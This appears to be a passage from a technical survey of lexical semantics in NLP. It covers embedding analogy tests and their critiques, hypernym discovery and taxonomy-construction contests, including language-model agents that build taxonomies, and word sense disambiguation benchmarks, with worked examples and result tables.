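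| Relation | Accuracy from the third word alone (%) | Accuracy with the offset (%) | Bits added by the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| plurals | 42.4 | 59.5 | 0.5 |
| capitals of the world | 27.5 | 81.0 | 1.6 |
| comparatives | 17.4 | 68.9 | 2.0 |
| superlatives | 1.3 | 46.6 | 5.1 |

### BATS and the relations that dictionaries record

*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a more balanced alternative to the Google set. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, so no relation can dominate the total. Ten relations concern inflection, such as plurals, and ten concern derivation, in which a prefix or suffix makes a new word. Another ten are encyclopedic, such as capitals or animal sounds. The last ten are lexicographic, the kind a dictionary or WordNet would record,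 including synonyms, opposites, parts and hypernyms.

Accuracy on the lexicographic relations is very low. Google's news embeddings answer 69% of the inflection questions correctly and 6% of the lexicographic ones. Chiang and colleagues list results for individual relations, before they deleted any sentences. They also counted how often the right word was among the 50 nearest to the target:

| Relation | Example | Right word nearest (%) | Right word in nearest 50 (%) |
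|---|---|---|---|
| capital and country | Hanoi : Vietnam :: Rome : Italy | 71.6 | 95.1 |
| exact synonyms | help : aid :: child : kid | 27.8 | 85.8 |
| hypernyms of animals | human : primate :: cat : feline | 9.6 | 67.1 |
| other hypernyms | pastry : food :: plum : fruit | 4.7 | 43.0 |
| whole and part | day : hour :: dollar : cent | 2.9 | 49.8 |

Part of the failure on hypernyms comes from the scoring. Chiang and colleagues accepted only the first answer that BATS lists for each word, usually the most specific, so "mammal" or "animal" would count as a mistake for "cat". Still, the embeddings usually placed the right answer near the original word. "Feline" was near "cat", for example, but adding the offset from another pair to "cat" did not identify "feline" as the answer.

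Geometry gives a reason to expect this. Suppose one offset h led from every word to its hypernym. Then poodle + h and terrier + h would both equal "dog", which is possible only if "poodle" and "terrier" have the same embedding. The relation is also transitive, so poodle + h would have to equal "animal" as well as "dog". No fixed offset can represent such a relation exactly. Pairing American cities with their states raises the same difficulty, because several cities share a state. Synonyms have no natural order, so a pair could equally well be written help : aid or aid : help, and reversing the pair reverses the offset. On the lexicographic relations as a group, Montalvão found that adding the offset cut the estimated accuracy from 0.7% to 0.3%.

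The rule that an answer can't repeat a word from the question also excludes some correct answers. Nissim and colleagues point out that the natural answer to cat : animal :: dog : ? is "animal", which the rule forbids. It also forbids "split" as the past tense of "split".

In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found that success on the analogies depends on how similar the words are to each other, both for the vector offset and for two better-performing methods. They argued against using the analogies as a benchmark or as a model of how embeddings represent relations. A low score on hypernyms does not mean an embedding lacks the information, since another method may still be able to extract it.

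### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

Analogies became well known outside the field as evidence of prejudice. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) generated gender analogies from embeddings and asked people which were stereotypes. Their instructions gave doctor : man :: nurse : woman as an example of a stereotype and king : man :: queen : woman as an appropriate analogy.

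Nissim and colleagues objected that the usual program cannot answer man : doctor :: woman : ? with "doctor", because "doctor" is one of the question words. It has to name some other word, and a reader then takes that word as a sign of bias. They ran the well-known examples on Google's news embeddings with and without the rule:

| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
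| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Without the rule, the formula repeats a question word for almost any question, including the one about the king, so the last column does not show that the embeddings are free of bias. The answer "doctor" is as uninformative about bias as "nurse". Nissim and colleagues hold that embeddings do contain human biases, as other methods have shown, but that analogies are a poor tool for finding them.

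Smaller choices also changed the answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a second formula that compares directions and allows only pairs of words within a set distance of each other. When they applied it to the 50,000 most frequent words, it returned "midwife" for "doctor". It could not return "gynecologist", which is the 51,839th most frequent word. Nissim and colleagues obtained "nurse", "doctors" and "woman" with other limits on distance and vocabulary.

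Researchers also chose which results to print. Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported in 2019 that "black" is to "criminal" as "caucasian" is to "police". They had accidentally reversed the query, and the analogy they had actually found was that "caucasian" is to "criminal" as "black" is to "police". They had looked through a list of top answers for examples of bias and found one even in the results of the reversed query.

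Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, attribute the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" to the similarity of "man" and "woman". If the two words have nearly the same embedding, adding one and subtracting the other changes little, and the answer is a word close to "computer programmer". They also found that measures of bias that don't use analogies can be unreliable. They tested four direct measures, which use a pair such as "she" and "he" to decide whether a word leans female or male, with ten such pairs on 320 professions. On one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Agreement between the ten pairs, measured by kappa, was between 0.29 and 0.45.

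### Separating the parts of the score

The critics had shown that the score mixes several things, but it was still possible that offsets were consistent and the test merely measured them badly. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, set out to separate the two possibilities. For the question a : b :: c : ?, the similarity between the target and the right answer d is proportional to

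(c + b − a)·d = c·d + (b − a)·(d − c) + (b − a)·c.

The first term on the right is large if c and d are similar words. The second is large if the two offsets are similar, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third does not depend on d, so it is the same for every candidate. For man : woman :: king : queen, with two numbers per word as before, the terms are

11.8 = 11.0 + 0.4 + 0.4.

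Nearly all of the total comes from the similarity of "king" and "queen". Fournier and colleagues calculated the average of each term for every BATS relation, using Google's news embeddings. The first term was again large. The second was always positive but nearly always smaller than the first.

The same algebra explains why "king" wins when the rule allows it. If all embeddings have length 1, the right answer d beats the third word c only when

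(b − a)·(d − c) > 1 − c·d.

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of the offset d − c. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about equally long, in which case the condition holds only if the cosine between them is above 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. The average cosine is 0.295 for inflections, or about 73 degrees, and lower for the other types of relation.

A positive average still does not prove that an embedding encodes a relation. Suppose all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another. The offset from France to Ottawa will then point in much the same direction as the offset from China to London, although both pairs are wrong. Fournier and colleagues therefore used two measures. Offset concentration is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. Pairing consistency compares the cosines for the true pairs with those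 for shuffled pairs, such as France with Ottawa. It is the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true pairs is higher than one drawn from the shuffled pairs, so 0.5 means that correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that the true pairs always come out ahead. For Google's news embeddings, the results were:

| Type of relation | Analogy accuracy (%) | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
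|---|---|---|---|---|
| inflection | 68.6 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| derivation | 15.8 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| encyclopedic | 19.8 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| lexicographic | 6.3 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

On the encyclopedic relations, most of the concentration remains after shuffling. It was even higher, at 0.260, when Fournier and colleagues paired the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another, so that the pairs had no common relation. The embeddings therefore separate countries from capitals much better than they match each country with its own capital. This explains why encyclopedic relations have higher analogy accuracy than derivational ones but lower pairing consistency.

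Some consistency remains after these corrections. Fournier and colleagues tested six kinds of embedding, including GloVe and the fixed word vectors inside BERT and GPT-2, and all six scored above 0.5 on all four types of relation. Consistency was strongest for inflections, where every embedding scored at least 0.65. On the lexicographic relations none scored above 0.552, so the offsets of true pairs were only slightly more alike than those of wrong pairs.

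A high score on the Google set was therefore good evidence that an embedding places related words close together and, for some relations such as superlatives, that the offset helps to choose among them. It was not evidence that each relation has a single direction, least of all "is a kind of", which is absent from the Google set and among the hardest relations in BATS. The score was also not enough to determine which of two embeddings encodes relations more consistently. Google's news embeddings answered 69% of the inflection questions in BATS correctly, while Numberbatch, which also draws on a hand-built database of facts about words, answered only 36%. Yet Numberbatch had the higher pairing consistency, at 0.924 against 0.851.

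## Hypernym discovery and taxonomy construction, 2015 to 2026

Most hypernym tests of the early 2010s gave a program two words and asked whether one was a hypernym of the other, which left room for lexical memorisation. In 2016 Luis Espinosa-Anke and colleagues proposed hypernym discovery instead, in which a program receives one word and must search a whole vocabulary for its hypernyms. Analogy questions already required a search of this kind. Contests in 2015 and 2016 set a larger task, taxonomy construction, in which a program must arrange all the terms in a given list into one hierarchy.

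### SemEval-2018 Task 9

*SemEval-2018 Task 9* (Camacho-Collados, Delli Bovi and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest that made hypernym discovery a standard test. Three of its five parts covered general vocabulary in English, Italian and Spanish, and the other two covered English terms from medicine and music. For each term, a program returned a ranked list of up to 15 hypernyms. The general English part had 1,500 terms for training and 1,500 for testing, and the other parts had 500 or 1,000 of each.

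The programs had to choose their answers from a fixed vocabulary. The English vocabulary contained every word that occurred at least five times in three billion words of web text, plus phrases of two or three words from existing databases. The organisers left out most very general terms, such as "entity", but kept "animal". They also labelled each test term as a concept or a name, to show whether "apple" meant the fruit or the company.

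To make the answer key, the organisers looked up each term in WordNet, Wikidata and other databases and collected the terms up to five levels above it. For English, three crowd workers judged every candidate, along with some random wrong ones, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 73%. Experts then corrected clear errors and added obvious missing answers. The answers for "sorrow" are "sadness" and "unhappiness", and those for the group Green Day are "artist", "rock band" and "band". The 1,500 English test terms have 7,048 answers, nearly five each.

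One of the measures was mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The reciprocal rank of a list is 1 divided by the position of its first correct answer, or 0 if the list has none, and MRR is the average over all N terms:

MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

Suppose a program's first correct answer is at rank 1 for "poodle" and at rank 4 for "sorrow", and it finds none for "guacamole". Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.417. A program that put a correct answer first for 417 terms in 1,000 and missed all the others would have the same score, so an MRR of 0.417 does not mean that correct answers typically appear at rank 2 or 3.

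The contest's main measure, mean average precision (MAP), depends on the whole list, whereas MRR ignores everything after the first correct answer. The results below are multiplied by 100. For every term, the baseline listed the 15 most frequent hypernyms in the training data.

| Test | Winner | Winner's MAP | Baseline's MAP | Winner's MRR | Baseline's MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | CRIM | 19.8 | 8.8 | 36.1 | 21.4 |
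| Italian | 300-sparsans | 12.1 | 7.8 | 25.1 | 19.4 |
| Spanish | NLP_HZ | 20.0 | 12.2 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| Medicine | CRIM | 34.1 | 28.9 | 54.6 | 35.8 |
| Music | CRIM | 41.0 | 33.3 | 60.9 | 51.5 |

CRIM combined Hearst-style patterns with a learned projection, which maps a term's embedding to a point near the embeddings of its hypernyms. No single offset can lead from every word to its hypernym, and a projection avoids this problem because it can move different words in different directions.

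Scores were higher for medicine and music than for general English, but specialised terms were not necessarily easier to understand. A few hypernyms recur often in these fields, so the baseline also did well. CRIM's MAP was 11 points above the baseline's in English but only 5 points above it in medicine. In the English test, scores were likewise higher for names than for concepts, because a program can often get a name right by answering "person" or "company". The baseline's MAP was 18.4 on names and 4.7 on concepts.

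The contest also showed that producing hypernyms is much harder than judging them. SLQS, which had separated hypernyms from parts almost perfectly on BLESS, had a MAP of 0.6 in English, and APSyn had 1.4. The organisers gave these measures the 50 words most similar to each term as candidates. Many of the wrong answers from APSyn and a third measure were words of the same kind, such as "Exodus" for "Genesis", or words that often occur together, such as "orange" and "juice".

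Some answers that were scored as wrong were correct. For each system, the organisers hand-checked 50 first answers that were not in the key. In English, 22% of CRIM's checked answers were correct. For the website About.com, the key had "website" but not "web site". In Spanish, the key for *facultad* included the meaning "part of a university" but not "ability". The organisers found that higher-scoring systems tended to have more of these uncredited correct answers, so the scores may have understated the differences between systems.

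### From a list of terms to a tree

Bordea, Buitelaar and colleagues (2015), in *SemEval-2015 Task 17*, divide taxonomy construction into three stages: extracting a field's terms from text, proposing "is a kind of" links between them, and organising the links into a consistent hierarchy. Their contest skipped the first stage by supplying the terms. It covered chemicals, equipment, food and science, with lists of 429 to 17,584 terms. Each field had two reference taxonomies, one from WordNet and the other from specialist sources and Wikipedia.

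The last stage is necessary because links that look reasonable one at a time may form a cycle. If pasta is a kind of noodle and a noodle is a kind of pasta, neither is above the other. One remedy is to score every possible link and choose the tree with the highest total. Suppose a program gives these scores:

| Term | Possible parent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pasta | noodle | 0.7 |
| pasta | food | 0.6 |
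| noodle | pasta | 0.9 |
| noodle | food | 0.3 |

Choosing the best parent for each term separately produces the cycle. The best tree with "food" at the top has "pasta" under "food" and "noodle" under "pasta", for a total of 1.5. The program therefore doesn't use the best individual parent for "pasta".

Most teams in 2015 did not attempt this stage. Of the 45 taxonomies they submitted, 18 had no cycles, and only 10 of these were also connected. Six of those 10 came from the only team with a method for organising the links.

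To score a taxonomy, the organisers compared its links, or edges, with those of the reference:

edge precision = links in both / links in the system's taxonomy

edge recall = links in both / links in the reference

Edge F1 combines the two as usual. Later studies also report ancestor F1, which compares all pairs of a term and anything above it, however many steps apart. A small reference tree shows how the two scores treat a sensible link that the reference lacks:

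- food
  - fruit
    - lemon
  - vegetable
    - tomato

Imagine four systems that reproduce this tree except, in some cases, for the position of "tomato":

| Parent of "tomato" | Edge F1 | Ancestor F1 |
|---|---|---|
| vegetable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| food | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| fruit | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| lemon | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A tomato is botanically a fruit, but if the reference taxonomy lists "tomato" only under "vegetable", a system that puts it under "fruit" gets the same edge F1 as one that puts it under "lemon". Ancestor F1 ranks "fruit" above "lemon", but it gives an even higher score to a system that puts "tomato" directly under "food". A system that listed "tomato" under both "fruit" and "vegetable" would have an edge precision of 0.80, because only four of its five links would match the reference, although all five are defensible.

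Because of such cases, the organisers had human judges check a sample of the links that were missing from the references. The judges rejected true but overly general links, such as one from "lemon" directly to "food", because a lemon is more precisely a fruit. Agreement between the judges, measured by kappa, was 0.65.

The best system of 2015, LT3, had an average edge precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.63. It looked terms up in WordNet, among other methods, and half of the reference taxonomies came from WordNet. A baseline that only compared spellings, placing "network science" under "science", for example, came second in F1. Its precision was 0.54, higher than any team's, and its recall was 0.24. Bordea and colleagues suggested removing such easy links from the test.

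Bordea, Lefever and Buitelaar (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 13*, repeated the contest with environment, food and science, and added Dutch, French and Italian. The spelling baseline had the best edge F1 on four of the six English taxonomies, with scores between 0.30 and 0.39. Linguists translated the English reference taxonomies into the other languages, which introduced cycles into one of the translations. The Italian words *cibo* and *vitto*, translations of "food" and "fare", are near-synonyms, and each became a hypernym of the other. The linguists also found mistakes in the English original, such as "conserve" being listed as a kind of "confiture".

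In the 2016 check of missing links, an annotator accepted 81% of the links sampled from the USAAR system for the WordNet food taxonomy, and 32% of those from TAXI. For a science taxonomy taken from a European Union thesaurus, the figures were 0% and 2%. An incomplete reference therefore lowers scores most for systems with many good extra links, and the edge score alone is not enough to identify these systems. These percentages are rough because only one person judged each sample.

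### Training language models on hierarchies

TaxoLLaMA, published in 2024, is the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, further trained on WordNet's nouns and verbs. Augello and McCrae (2025), in *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models*, give its MRR on the English part of the 2018 contest as 54.4, compared with 36.1 for CRIM. They also cite another 2024 study by TaxoLLaMA's developers, on taxonomy learning, as evidence that a model needs a term's definition as well as the term.

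Liu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *OntoTune*, used a different kind of training, based on the medical terminology SNOMED CT. They asked the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write about a medical term, then asked again with the term's definition, hypernyms and synonyms in the prompt. Where the two answers differed greatly, they assumed that the model had not mastered this information. They then trained it to give its own second answer without the extra information in the prompt.

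For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 3 directly on SNOMED CT's links, following TaxoLLaMA's method. All the Llama models also trained on the contest's own examples. Their MRR scores, with the best from the contest itself, were:

| System | English | Italian | Spanish | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best entry in 2018 | 36.1 | 25.1 | 37.6 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 53.1 | 54.9 |
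| Llama 3, trained directly on SNOMED CT | 48.4 | 39.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |
| OntoTune | 53.0 | 47.7 | 53.8 | 65.5 |

Llama 3 accounted for most of the improvement on the three general tests before any training on a hierarchy. OntoTune added only 1.4 points in English. It added 10.7 points in medicine, but SNOMED CT, the hierarchy used for training, was also a source of the medical answer key, so the model may have seen some of the "discovered" hypernyms in training. An earlier system based on embeddings had already reached 64.5 in medicine.

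Liu and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to write a definition of each test term, which they included in the language models' prompts. The 2018 contest did not provide definitions. Definitions often name a hypernym, as WordNet's definition of "poodle" does, so a model can answer correctly by copying the hypernym.

Augello and McCrae tested TaxoLLaMA on hypernym links between adjectives. WordNet has no such links, though "skillful" is arguably broader than "deft", so they took 450 linked pairs from Polish and Dutch wordnets and translated them into English. Two annotators then kept a pair only if the broader adjective could replace the narrower one in a sentence without contradicting it, which left 302 pairs. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.61 and 0.65 on successive samples.

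On 91 of these pairs, TaxoLLaMA had an MRR of 9.4 without definitions and 25.8 with them. After training on 211 other pairs, with synonyms of the hypernyms added, its scores rose to 23.6 and 33.3. These scores are far below its 54.4 on the SemEval test, but the two tests differ in more than the presence of WordNet links. The answer key for adjectives is narrower, and before this training, the model answered only with nouns 58% of the time when it had no definitions. It apparently didn't recognise many of the words as adjectives, which is a different problem from not knowing which adjective is broader.

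Definitions could also mislead the models. The answer key listed "real" as the hypernym of "extant", but one trained version answered "existent", probably because the definition of "extant" begins "still in existence". WordNet treats "real" and "existent" as synonyms in this sense, so the answer was correct under the version of the key that included synonyms, but not under the version with one hypernym per adjective.

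### Systems that build the tree

The models in these tests named hypernyms for one term at a time. To build a taxonomy, a system has to make its answers for all the terms fit together. Ling, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *BoostTaxo*, divide the work between a small language model and a large one:

1. The system finds a definition of each term in Wikipedia, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrites it to suit the topic.
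2. A model with four billion parameters judges whether each term is a kind of each other term, using five wordings such as "X is a type of Y". The system keeps the 10 best candidates for a term's parent and adds the 5 terms with the most similar definitions.
3. GPT-4o compares the candidates, picks three and scores them.
4. GPT-4o then sees how each candidate fits into the emerging hierarchy, for instance whether it is a likely parent of many other terms and so may be too general. It can reduce a candidate's score by up to half.
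5. An algorithm finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ling and colleagues tested the system on 114 small taxonomies from WordNet, with 11 to 50 terms each, and on larger ones of 80 to 120 terms. The larger ones came from DBLP, a collection of computer science abstracts, and from the science part of the 2016 contest. The main rival was Chain-of-Layer, which prompts a language model to build a taxonomy from the top down, one level at a time. The edge F1 scores, multiplied by 100, include these:

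| System | Model | Solved examples in the prompt | WordNet | DBLP | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMScorer | GPT-2 | 0 | 37.3 | 26.0 | 42.4 |
| Chain-of-Layer | GPT-4 | 0 | 56.4 | 37.8 | 52.4 |
| Chain-of-Layer | GPT-4o | 0 | 50.1 | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| Chain-of-Layer | GPT-4o | 5 | 62.0 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| BoostTaxo | GPT-4o | 0 | 63.5 | 48.6 | 60.9 |

BoostTaxo has the best scores among systems without solved examples, but Chain-of-Layer with five examples does better on DBLP. BoostTaxo gives each term one parent. If the reference tree does too, both trees have the same number of links, and edge F1 is the share of terms with the right parent. On that basis, more than a third of the WordNet terms were under the wrong parent. Some errors flattened the hierarchy, such as putting "tomato" directly under "food". Others added unnecessary levels, or put a term under one of its siblings or in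 the wrong branch.

Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents*, let a language model edit a taxonomy tree step by step. Their agent, TIGA, can add a term under a parent, remove a term, view a branch, or revise written rules for organising the topic. It must give a reason for every change. The software rejects impossible changes, such as adding a term under a parent that is not in the tree. The agent also receives a record of its earlier actions and their results. For a taxonomy of meat, it wrote rules for grouping the cuts and revised them as it worked.

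They used WordNet, DBLP, the 2016 contest data and parts of the taxonomy that Google uses for shopping. The edge F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs, were:

| System | Model | Solved examples | WordNet | DBLP | 2016 contest | Google products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Layer | Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 61.5 | 40.3 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Chain-of-Layer | Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
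| TIGA | Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 66.9 | 55.3 | 64.6 | 71.2 |
| TIGA | GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 44.9 |

With Gemma, TIGA beat Chain-of-Layer on all four data sets. The choice of model could matter even more than the choice of method, since TIGA's score on Google products fell 26 points when it used GPT-5.4-mini. TIGA also needed about 1,008 calls to GPT-5.4-mini to build the 18 taxonomies from the 2016 contest, while Chain-of-Layer needed about 161.

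The editing tools help keep the tree valid, with one parent for each term and no cycles, but a valid tree can still be wrong. One of the 2015 baselines put every term directly under the top term, which always makes a valid tree, but its average edge precision was 0.02. Limniatis and colleagues also tried having a language model review the finished taxonomy. This raised edge F1 on WordNet to 74.3 but lowered it slightly on the 2016 data, so they warn against taking the reviewer's approval as a guarantee.

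Comparing WordNet with DBLP is a poor test of whether language models know everyday terms better than technical ones, because the taxonomies also differ in size. Both BoostTaxo and TIGA with Gemma did worst on DBLP, but the DBLP taxonomies in the TIGA study average about 91 terms and the WordNet ones about 20, so each DBLP term has many more possible parents. Size is not the only influence, since TIGA with Gemma had its best score on the Google taxonomies, which are as large as the DBLP ones. Researchers would need taxonomies that match in size and shape to measure the effect of technical vocabulary.

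### Recall, and what a reference tree can settle

BoostTaxo's prompts contain no solved taxonomies, but its language models may have been trained on the answers. WordNet has been public for decades, and Google's product taxonomy is also online. A model that had memorised the link from "poodle" to "dog" could reproduce it without inferring how the two concepts are related.

Memorization of WordNet affects some comparisons more than others. BoostTaxo scored 13 points higher on WordNet than Chain-of-Layer without examples. Both used GPT-4o, so the difference must come from the systems' methods and from BoostTaxo's Wikipedia definitions. BoostTaxo's 26-point lead over the GPT-2 system is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o may both reason better and have memorized more of WordNet. The adjective pairs are a better test of new links, although their Polish and Dutch originals were already public.

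Even if a system has not memorised the reference taxonomy, a match shows only that it arranged the terms as the compilers did. Compilers' choices depend on their purposes, as Kilgarriff argued about the makers of dictionaries. A shop may list tomatoes with vegetables and a botanist may list them with fruit, and neither is wrong. A match also does not show whether a model would draw the inferences that follow from the hierarchy.

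It is also unclear how high a score a system could reasonably reach. Limniatis and colleagues tried two stronger models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-terra, on five taxonomies where TIGA with Gemma had done poorly compared with Chain-of-Layer. Moving from luna to the more capable terra left TIGA's ancestor F1 at about 0.92 for a taxonomy of courses in a meal, and its scores fell for soup and prepared food. Some of the remaining disagreements may have come from debatable choices in the reference taxonomies, but five taxonomies are too few to tell. The contest organisers measured how often people agree about single links, but it would be more useful to compare these systems with how closely two people's trees match when both start from the same list of terms.

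## Models that read context, and the same-sense test, 2017 to 2026

Tests of hypernyms and taxonomies mostly present a term without a sentence, but in word sense disambiguation (WSD) the answer depends on the sentence. Trained WSD programs stayed at 70 to 73% F1 from the Senseval contests until the mid-2010s. Scores rose quickly after 2018, when models such as BERT began to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. Researchers could compare these scores directly because they had agreed on a common test set shortly before the rise.

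### One test from five contests

Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, combined the English all-words data from five contests: Senseval-2, Senseval-3, and the SemEval contests of 2007, 2013 and 2015. The resulting test has 7,253 items labelled with WordNet 3.0 senses. Systems normally train on SemCor. In the first comparison, systems that learned from labelled sentences clearly beat those that relied on resources such as WordNet, though a linear classifier using ordinary clues from nearby words was still hard to beat.

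In 1,301 of the test's items, or 18%, the word has only one sense in WordNet, so a system cannot get them wrong. A system that scores 80.7% on the whole test has therefore answered only 76.5% of the other items correctly. Always choosing a word's most common sense in SemCor gives 65.5% overall, but only 49.8% on verbs.

SemCor is little help with the remaining third of the items. For example, "plant" has ten senses in WordNet, but two of them account for 90% of its occurrences in SemCor, and five never occur there.

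### Nearest neighbours

The simplest way to use contextual representations is to choose the sense whose average vector in SemCor is nearest to the word's vector in context. *Learning Sense-Specific Static Embeddings using Contextualised Word Embeddings as a Proxy* (2021) describes a version that uses cosine similarity and ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT. BERT suits the method better than ELMo. According to Navigli, a 2019 comparison found that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate regions for its senses, while ELMo's do not.

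A sense that never occurs in SemCor has no average vector to compare with. In 2019 Daniel Loureiro and Alípio Jorge built LMMS, a system that also draws on WordNet's links and glosses to give every sense in WordNet a vector. LMMS scored 75.4%, compared with 73.7% for a plain classifier trained on BERT's vectors. For words it had not seen in training, the classifier used WordNet's first sense.

### BEM and the glosses

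Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss-Informed Biencoders*, made the gloss the main source of information about a sense. Their system, BEM, starts from two copies of BERT and trains them together. One copy reads the sentence and produces a vector r_w for the word in question. The other reads a gloss and produces a vector r_s for that sense. The score of a sense is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers:

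score(w, s) = r_w · r_s

For training, a function called softmax turns the scores of all the word's senses into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(s | w) = e^(r_w · r_s) / Σⱼ e^(r_w · r_sⱼ)

Suppose the sentence is "The plant makes car doors", r_w is (2, 1), and there are three candidate senses. With made-up gloss vectors, the calculation is:

| Sense of "plant" | Gloss vector | Score | e^score | Probability |
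|---|---|---|---|---|
| factory | (1, 2) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.84 |
| living organism | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| actor hidden in an audience | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |

The penalty for each training example is −log P of the right sense. Here it is 0.17, but it would be 2.17 if the right answer were the living organism. Training changes both copies of BERT to reduce the penalty, which brings the vectors of words and their correct glosses closer together. On the test, BEM picks the sense with the highest score, since softmax does not change the order of the scores.

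BEM scored 79.0%, compared with 77.0% for GlossBERT, a system of 2019 that reads the sentence together with one gloss at a time and judges whether they match. Nearly all of BEM's advantage over the plain classifier came from less common senses, as these F1 scores show:

| System | Items with the most common sense | Items with another sense |
|---|---|---|
| always WordNet's first sense | 100.0 | 0.0 |
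| plain classifier on BERT's vectors | 94.9 | 37.0 |
| BEM | 94.1 | 52.6 |
| BEM, with rare senses weighted more in training | 89.5 | 57.0 |

The last version did best on less common senses, but its overall score was only 77.6%, because about two thirds of the test items use the most common sense. Researchers who want the highest overall score therefore have a reason to keep some bias toward the most common sense.

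Glosses also helped with senses that SemCor lacks. BEM scored 68.9% on these, against 53.9% for always choosing the first sense. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer limited the training data to five examples per sense, BEM did about as well as the plain classifier trained on all of SemCor.

### ConSeC and the 80% mark

BEM turns each gloss into a vector without using the sentence or the other glosses. ESCHER, which Edoardo Barba and two colleagues published in 2021, combines the sentence and all candidate glosses into one text and learns to pick the right gloss. It scored 80.7%.

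*ConSeC* (Barba, Procopio and Navigli, 2021) extended this method by adding the glosses that the system has already chosen for nearby words. The system starts with the words that have the fewest senses, which are usually the easiest. In "A mouse takes more space than a trackball on the desk", it disambiguates "trackball" first and adds the gloss, an electronic device with a rotatable ball, to the text. It then chooses between the rodent and the hand-operated device as the meaning of "mouse".

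ConSeC scored 82.0%, or 83.2% with extra training data from WordNet's glosses and examples. The glosses chosen for the other words added about one point, since a version without them, but with the same underlying model and neighbouring sentences, scored 81.0%. When Barba and colleagues gave the trained system the least likely glosses for those words, it still scored 80.0%, so it relied mostly on the sentence itself.

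| System | Source of information about senses | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| most common sense | counts in SemCor | 65.5 |
| HCAN (2018) | neural network without BERT, with glosses | 71.1 |
| plain classifier | BERT's vectors | 73.7 |
| LMMS (2019) | nearest BERT-based sense vector | 75.4 |
| GlossBERT (2019) | sentence and one gloss, read together | 77.0 |
| BEM (2020) | separate vectors for word and gloss | 79.0 |
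| ESCHER (2021) | sentence and all glosses, read together | 80.7 |
| ConSeC (2021) | the same, plus glosses of nearby words | 82.0 |

ConSeC had passed 80%, which researchers often cited as the level of human performance based on older figures for annotator agreement. It scored 82.3% on the Senseval-2 part of the test, where annotators had agreed 75% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures suggested that the task was solved.

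### The items that every system missed

Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, rejected that conclusion after looking at the errors. Low agreement between annotators does not explain some of them. One test sentence describes banks "battling against a strong wind in the USA". ESCHER chose the sense of moving air, although the wind is clearly a metaphor for a force that influences events. Another system that had passed 80% chose the sense of a small indefinite number for "a couple", which referred to two therapy clients.

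Maru and colleagues ran seven systems, including BEM, GlossBERT and ESCHER, and found 541 items that all of them got wrong. WordNet's first sense was a correct answer for only 2% of these items, but the systems chose it 63 to 80% of the time. This is partly because of how the items were selected, since systems that favour the first sense will rarely all miss an item where it is correct. But the bias also appears in the full test, where the first sense is correct for 65.2% of the items and the systems chose it for 69 to 81%. On the 2,525 items where the first sense is wrong, ESCHER scored 55.2% and BEM 50.5%.

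The usual F1 score hides this weakness because most test items use common senses. Maru and colleagues recommended also reporting macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each sense. If a test has nine items with one sense of a word and one item with another, a program that always gives the first sense has a usual score of 90%. Its F1 is about 95% for the common sense and 0% for the rare one, so its macro F1 is about 47%. On the full test, ESCHER's usual F1 is 80.7% and its macro F1 is 76.4%.

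Maru and colleagues then asked a linguist with long experience of WordNet to review the answer key. The review left out the 2007 data and words with only one sense. The linguist's verdicts, in percent, were:

| Verdict on the existing label | All 5,523 items reviewed | The 500 of these that every system missed |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 72.6 | 44.6 |
| correct, but other senses also fit | 9.4 | 20.4 |
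| wrong sense | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| no suitable sense in WordNet | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| wrong word form or part of speech | 3.2 | 3.0 |

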